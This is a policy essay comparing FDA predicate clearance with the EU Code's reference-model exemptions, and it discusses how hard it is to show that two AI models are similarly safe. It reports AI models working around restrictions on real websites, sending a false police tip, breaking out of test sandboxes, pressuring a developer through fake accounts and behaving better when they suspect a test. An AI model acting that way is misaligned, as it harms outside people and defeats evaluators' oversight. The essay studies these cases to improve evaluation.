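*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that a typical radiology product had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year without a clinical performance study and a 3.7% chance with one, but the margins of uncertainty were several times larger than the difference. These results concern how well a manufacturer tested its own device, so they don't show whether medical AI inherits faults from its predicates.

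### When a reference model proves faulty

An AI developer may discover a fault in a reference model after using comparisons with that model to justify releasing others. The 510(k) pathway and the EU Code of Practice handle this situation very differently.

| | 510(k) pathway | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What disqualifies the reference | Removal by the FDA on its own initiative, or a court finding that the device is misbranded or adulterated | Loss of any condition for a safe reference model, for example because of new evidence of unacceptable risk |
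| Effect of a voluntary recall or withdrawal | None in itself | Depends on what it reveals about the risk |
| Products that already relied on the reference | Keep their clearance unless the FDA acts against them | Need another reference within six months, or the developer must complete the assessment it skipped |
| Who has to act | The FDA | The developer |

The Code's rule is stricter because it applies to models already on the market. If the same rule had applied to hip implants, the Australian registry's report of September 2008 could have started the six-month period. By March 2009, before the worldwide recall in 2010, DePuy would have had to find a better predicate for its new sizes or show independently that they were safe.

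Affected models should also be easier to find than affected devices. Zargar and Carr had to reconstruct the ancestry of mesh from individual summaries, and in 128 cases the FDA's website did not identify the predicates. Under the Code, the AI Office could identify the affected models from their Model Reports. If exempted models cannot become references themselves, each affected model would be only one step from the faulty reference.

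However, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 less than three months after Opus 4, and a developer working at that pace could release two more models before the six-month deadline. The rule also depends on the developer recognising that its reference model is no longer safe, and doing so would bring it extra work and possibly bad publicity.

#### Unintended actions by Claude

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

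In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 the previous October, about nine months before the incident. A developer that releases eight models a year would have released six more in that time. The incident shows that a fault can be found long after a model is assessed, when the developer may already have used that model as a reference. It is not evidence that any later Claude model went untested because it resembled Haiku 4.5.

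Although the false tip did almost no harm, a tendency to work around restrictions is relevant to the risk of loss of human control. Under the EU Code's risk-by-risk comparison, a model with this tendency could lose its status as a safe reference for that risk but keep it for biological weapons.

An AI developer also has an advantage over a hip implant manufacturer, which cannot retest an implant inside a patient without another operation. The developer can recreate the situation in which the reference model misbehaved and test every later model in it within days. If a later model behaves the same way, the developer has observed the inherited fault rather than inferred it from the model's ancestry. Good behaviour is useful evidence that the model did not inherit the fault, though weaker if the model recognises the test.

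Cutting off internet access during Anthropic's evaluations protects outside websites from any model being tested. It does not change how the models behave, and customers may still give them internet access. A later model built from a faulty one would therefore need its own test for the fault, even if the developer's evaluations were already safe.

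## Whether two AI models can be shown to be similar enough

A developer can test a later model for one known fault, but to excuse the model from a full assessment, the developer must show something much broader, that nothing relevant to safety has changed much. The FDA's equivalence test breaks this down into three questions, about intended use, technology and new safety concerns. The agency already asks these questions about medical AI.

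### The three questions in medical AI

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices held 521 authorisations in October 2022, and Emergo by UL put the figure at more than 1,300 for the end of 2025. Most of these devices are for radiology, and most radiological imaging devices are Class II products that go through 510(k) review, as the FDA scientists Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues explain in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

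Intended use is easy to compare when a program has one job, as ContaCT does. But many imaging products have a very general use, such as producing images of the whole body. Their manufacturers usually supply laboratory measurements and overall ratings of image quality, but generally don't supply results for a particular task such as finding small tumours. Delfino and colleagues defend this practice because a clinical study for every possible task would conflict with the least burdensome rule. They also warn doctors not to assume that anyone has evaluated every use.

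They illustrate the danger with a study by Jensen and colleagues, in which three readers searched liver scans for metastases, tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body. One set of scans used a standard dose of radiation and conventional processing, and the other used a lower dose and AI processing.

| Measure | Standard dose, conventional processing | Lower dose, AI processing |
|---|---|---|
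| Average quality rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio in the metastases | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Metastases found, out of 161 | 159 | 136 |

The AI images looked better and had a stronger signal, but the readers missed 25 metastases in them, compared with two in the other images. The dose and the processing both differed between the two sets of images, so the study cannot show which caused the extra misses. Even so, the results show that a product can match or beat another on general measures of quality and still do worse at the task the doctor ordered the scan for.

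AI processing can also fail in a new way. When conventional software has too little data, the image usually looks poor, so the radiologist is careful with it. A neural network may fill the gaps with plausible detail learned from other patients. Delfino and colleagues describe a 30-year-old man whose AI-processed hip scan showed cartilage damage that he did not have. Whether this raises a different question of safety depends on how the question is worded, as it did for the laser and the blade. "Does the image show what is in the patient?" applies to both types of software, while "Does the software invent disease?" applies mainly to AI.

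The technology of a medical AI product can differ greatly from that of its predicate. Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that contained no AI. In radiology, the AI's task also changed frequently along the chain. The researchers considered this a safety concern, though they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI.

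A company's own updates can change the task too. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined 416 AI devices and counted an update whenever a manufacturer cited its own earlier AI product of the same type as the predicate. They found 101 devices with at least one update. In 55 cases the manufacturer had added a prediction task, as when a program that found wrist fractures was extended to ankles and elbows. Manufacturers reported retraining the model on new data for only six of the devices, and gave some indication of how much data they had used for only three of those. For another 22 devices, the public documents described changes to the model in vague phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements". Outsiders often cannot tell from the FDA's files how much an updated product differs from its predicate.

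### Direct comparison on labelled cases

If two programs have the same narrow task, a reviewer can run both on the same cases with known answers and count their mistakes. It then matters much less that only one of them uses a neural network. With 1,000 scans that show a blocked vessel, for example, a reviewer can measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about two percentage points.

Wu and colleagues showed the strength of this method and a condition on it. They trained models with the same network design to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, each using X-rays from one of three American hospitals. Then they retrained each model on 5,000 X-rays from one of the other hospitals and tested it at both the original hospital and the new one. They measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

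| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Model from the National Institutes of Health, tested at Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.645 | 0.883 |
| The same model, tested at the National Institutes of Health | 0.835 | 0.691 |

Across all six combinations of hospitals, retraining raised the AUC at the new hospital by an average of 0.075 and lowered it at the original one by 0.176. A manufacturer that tested only at the new hospital would have reported a clear improvement. The models were experimental, and retraining on a mixture of X-rays from both hospitals might have avoided the loss. But a fairly small amount of new data made the model much worse for its original patients, even though the network's design stayed the same. The fact that a model was developed from a good one is therefore weak evidence that it performs similarly.

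The researchers could measure the damage because they had labelled X-rays from every hospital. Direct comparison works for narrow medical AI when reviewers have cases that represent the patients doctors will use the product on. It does not work when the predicate performs a different task, because the two products then have no test in common.

### General-purpose models have no single intended use

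A frontier model has so many uses that its developer can describe its intended use only in terms that would fit every other frontier model. In this respect it is more like a whole-body imaging system than like ContaCT, and overall measures of quality have the same weakness for the model as for the imaging system.

The EU Code of Practice avoids this problem by comparing models one risk at a time. In effect, it replaces the intended use with a list of possible harms, which gives evaluators something specific to test. But each harm still covers many tasks. Helping with a biological weapon could mean choosing a virus, obtaining materials, correcting a failed experiment or planning the release, and a new model might improve at only one of these.

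The comparison also has to specify what the developer is offering, including the model's safeguards and who can use it. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested Claude Mythos 5 on hacking, it switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to models on general release. Two models with the same underlying ability may pose very different risks if only one has these safeguards. The risks may also differ between a version for vetted security firms and a version for the public, even if their parameters are identical.

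### Why equal benchmark scores can hide a difference

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Under the Code, a developer can support an exemption with lightweight benchmarks on which the new model scores no higher than the reference model. Two models can get the same score for several reasons even when they are not equally capable.

The simplest problem is saturation. Suppose the reference model solves 34 of 35 hacking challenges and the new one solves all 35. The difference looks negligible, but the new model might also solve far harder challenges that the test does not include. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, explains why this is a problem for safety policies under which developers justify releases partly by citing an upper limit on what a model can do. One of its suggestions is to use problems that nobody has solved. That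 would avoid a ceiling, but two models with different abilities could both score zero.

Testers can also miss an ability because of weak elicitation, meaning that their prompts, tools and supporting software do not bring out a model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on tests of programming, hacking and AI research, because the results differ so much. Suppose two models each complete 40% of a set of tasks with a simple prompt, but with better tools one completes 50% and the other 75%. A developer that ran only the simple version would call them equal. Conversely, if a developer has improved its elicitation methods since it tested the reference model, the new model will appear to have gained more than it has.

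The choice of test can change the apparent speed of progress. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, checked four measures of AI progress for a recent acceleration. Three showed one, but the fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed steady progress. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. A developer that compared two models only on this kind of test could miss most of the improvement that users with better tools would get.

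A model can also gain new tools after the comparison. One that could only write text when its developer assessed it may later be able to run programs, browse the internet and direct copies of itself. Its parameters are the same, but it can do things that neither the original assessment nor the comparison covered.

To reduce dependence on any one test, researchers combine many. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic has adapted for its own use, places models and benchmarks on one scale, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a common form of the method, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

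σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, evaluators can compare two models that have not taken all the same tests.

The index is useful for showing that one model is broadly stronger than another, but much less useful for showing that two models are equally safe. It reduces every ability to the single number C_m, so a model that is better at virology and worse at programming than its reference can have the same score. Like any index, it also leaves out abilities that nobody thought to test.

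Evaluators are also short of time. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that faster releases and rising computing costs were squeezing them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the independent evaluation group METR, concluded in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Evaluators therefore have more reason to use a quick comparison, even as such comparisons become less reliable.

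### Compute and pretraining loss

Developers have therefore looked for a measure that does not depend on a list of tasks. The obvious candidate is training computation, which they can record exactly, but it may not track capability reliably. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, because better algorithms had contributed more to the gains than extra computation.

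American laws such as California's SB 53 use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for a frontier model. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a rule based on this number alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would not make computation a better measure of how much two models differ.

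#### Adjusting for better algorithms

Effective compute, which Anthropic used until February 2026, is meant to correct for better algorithms. But the size of the correction depends on the scale of the training run in which a developer measures it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a network works on each input. The design might have the same effect as using 1.1 times as much computation in a small training run of 10²⁰ operations, and four times as much in a run of 10²⁵.

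Under Anthropic's old rule, a developer that estimated the gain from small experiments would have recorded a 10% increase, far below the fourfold limit. At full scale, the same change would have reached that limit by itself and required a full assessment. Davidson was writing about whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, but the difficulty applies to any rule that counts effective compute. A developer can avoid the error by measuring the finished model's performance, but it then has to rely on benchmarks again.

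#### What loss leaves out

Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. Developers measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the stage in which they reward a model for good answers and actions. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss suits this purpose because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, does not saturate as easily as a benchmark and can give a warning before the later stages of training begin.

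A fall in loss may not reliably show how far a new model has moved from its reference, because the same fall has gone with different gains in measured capability at different times. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, for METR, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Scores on capability tests did not speed up as much, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, and researchers do not agree on why.

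Kaplan published losses for Anthropic's models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and made the same comparison for OpenAI's models. The figures below come from a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
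| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable. o1 and GPT-4o have the same loss, but o1 scores more than 15 points higher on the index. A rule based on loss would also rank GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 has the higher capability score. Much of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning, whose effect loss does not measure.

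Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, without weakening the finished product. Customers do not pay for a low loss. To lower a model's score on an index of capabilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which auditors are more likely to catch. This matters especially for exemptions, because a developer seeking one could distort loss more easily than capability scores.

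A large change in compute or loss is still a good reason for developers to begin a full assessment, but a small change doesn't justify skipping one, because these measures leave out whatever reinforcement learning and new tools have added.

### When a new model raises a new question

A benchmark can miss a difference between models entirely, as a hacking test of Mythos 5 shows. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

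The usual score for this kind of exercise is the number of flags a model retrieves. Two models could retrieve the same number, one by staying inside the simulated network and the other by attacking strangers' systems. A reviewer who asked only how good the models are at hacking would find them equivalent. Whether a model respects the limits of its task matters more, but reviewers may not have seen a need to ask this about earlier models that could not carry out such an attack.

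Reviewers can often predict from a device's design which new questions it will raise. If a laser replaces a blade, for example, they know to ask about heat. An AI developer may know exactly what it changed in training and still be unable to predict what the model will do differently. The third part of the FDA's test is therefore the hardest to apply to AI models, because it depends on someone being able to identify the dangers of a technological difference by examining it.

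### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic's next models behaved much better. When tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). If these rates carried over to ordinary use, Mythos 5.2 would easily pass a comparison with Mythos 5 on this behaviour.

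But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

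A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *x* its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and *y* its rate when it does not. The rate that evaluators observe is

*sx* + (1 − *s*)*y*.

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 behaved exactly as badly as Mythos 5 when it did not suspect a test, with *y* at 39%, and perfectly when it did. Evaluators would observe a rate of 3.1% if it suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios. AISI found a higher level of suspicion than that, so test recognition alone could produce the whole improvement.

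This is a possibility, not an estimate, because AISI's 96% comes from a different test, and a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may decide that it is not, or behave the same way regardless. XenoSpectrum reported that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. The sandbox figures cannot resolve this disagreement because they combine both effects in one number.

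The bias does not always make a model look better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the hacking exercise for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and attacked them, giving invalid reasons for this belief. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested deserves less weight, because it may be behaving well only for the test.

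Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic, but models are getting better at spotting artificial ones. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests for METR. Newer models were better at telling the two types apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

Another approach is to compare two models only in scenarios where neither voices suspicion. If suspicion is voiced in 96% of scenarios, about 20 out of 500 would remain, and those would probably be unusual. A model may also have suspicions that it does not write down. Kaplan accepts that some recent models have become harder to read in this respect. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written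 reasoning when asked.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can also confuse comparisons among models trained at the same time. Anthropic put Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 through the same round of later training, then scored each for misaligned behaviour (lower is better). The scores were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 respectively. Kaplan took this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretrained models learn good behaviour more readily. But Fable 5.2, which had the best score, also scored highest for awareness of being tested.

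### Evidence that would support a claim of similarity

Four types of evidence can support each other, because each may reveal something that the others miss.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | A new base model, new data or new rewards | Unexpected effects of a change that seemed minor |
| The same tests on both models | Differences in the tested abilities and behaviour | Untested abilities, and behaviour that depends on recognising a test |
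| Analysis of the models' internal workings | Changes that do not appear in their answers, including unspoken suspicion | Anything researchers do not know how to find |
| Monitoring after release | Faults that appear in ordinary use | Harm that is rare, hidden or slow to appear |

A claim of similarity is most plausible when both models come from the same pretrained model and the developer can list every later change, including the reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, each with its own tasks and rewards, and Kaplan notes that a flaw in the rewards of even one can strengthen bad behaviour when training is intensive. A developer that added 50 environments could therefore introduce a serious fault while truthfully describing the new model as a small update. As with the retrained X-ray models, evaluators can use the record of changes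 to decide where to look, but they still have to test whether the changes did any damage.

For those tests, the developer should run both models again under the same conditions, with the same tools and equally careful elicitation, instead of comparing new results with the reference model's old ones. It also needs enough runs to estimate the rates precisely. If the runs are independent, nine bad runs out of 43 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 36%. Suppose both models misbehave in 3% of scenarios, and the developer wants to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. By a standard calculation, it needs roughly 4,600 scenarios for each model to have an 80% chance of passing a model that is equal, while keeping the chance of wrongly passing one that is worse by the whole margin at 2.5%. An AI developer can automate most of this work, whereas a maker of hip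 implants could not run a trial of that size for every new part.

Internal analysis could help show whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, which running more scenarios cannot do. Researchers can look for patterns of activity inside the model that accompany this suspicion, suppress them and run the same scenarios again. If bad behaviour then rises sharply in the new model but not in the reference model, their similar scores were misleading. If it stays low in both, the claim of similarity is stronger. However, suppressing a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, and nobody can yet work out a complete list of a model's abilities from its parameters.

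An outsider should be able to check all this, because the developer benefits if the models are judged similar. Kaplan's proposal combines pretraining loss, as an early warning, with scores for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators with access much like an employee's would examine the company's strongest unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting such evaluators. They could also see the training records and failed tests that a published comparison leaves out.

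After release, the developer can compare how often the two models cause problems in real work, where a model has less reason to expect a test. If a monitor watches a million tasks and finds no serious incident, the true rate is probably below about three per million, provided the monitor would have caught every incident. If it would have caught only half, the limit rises to about six per million. This evidence comes too late to justify the release, but it can help in deciding whether the model should stay available and whether it is fit to be the reference for the next one.
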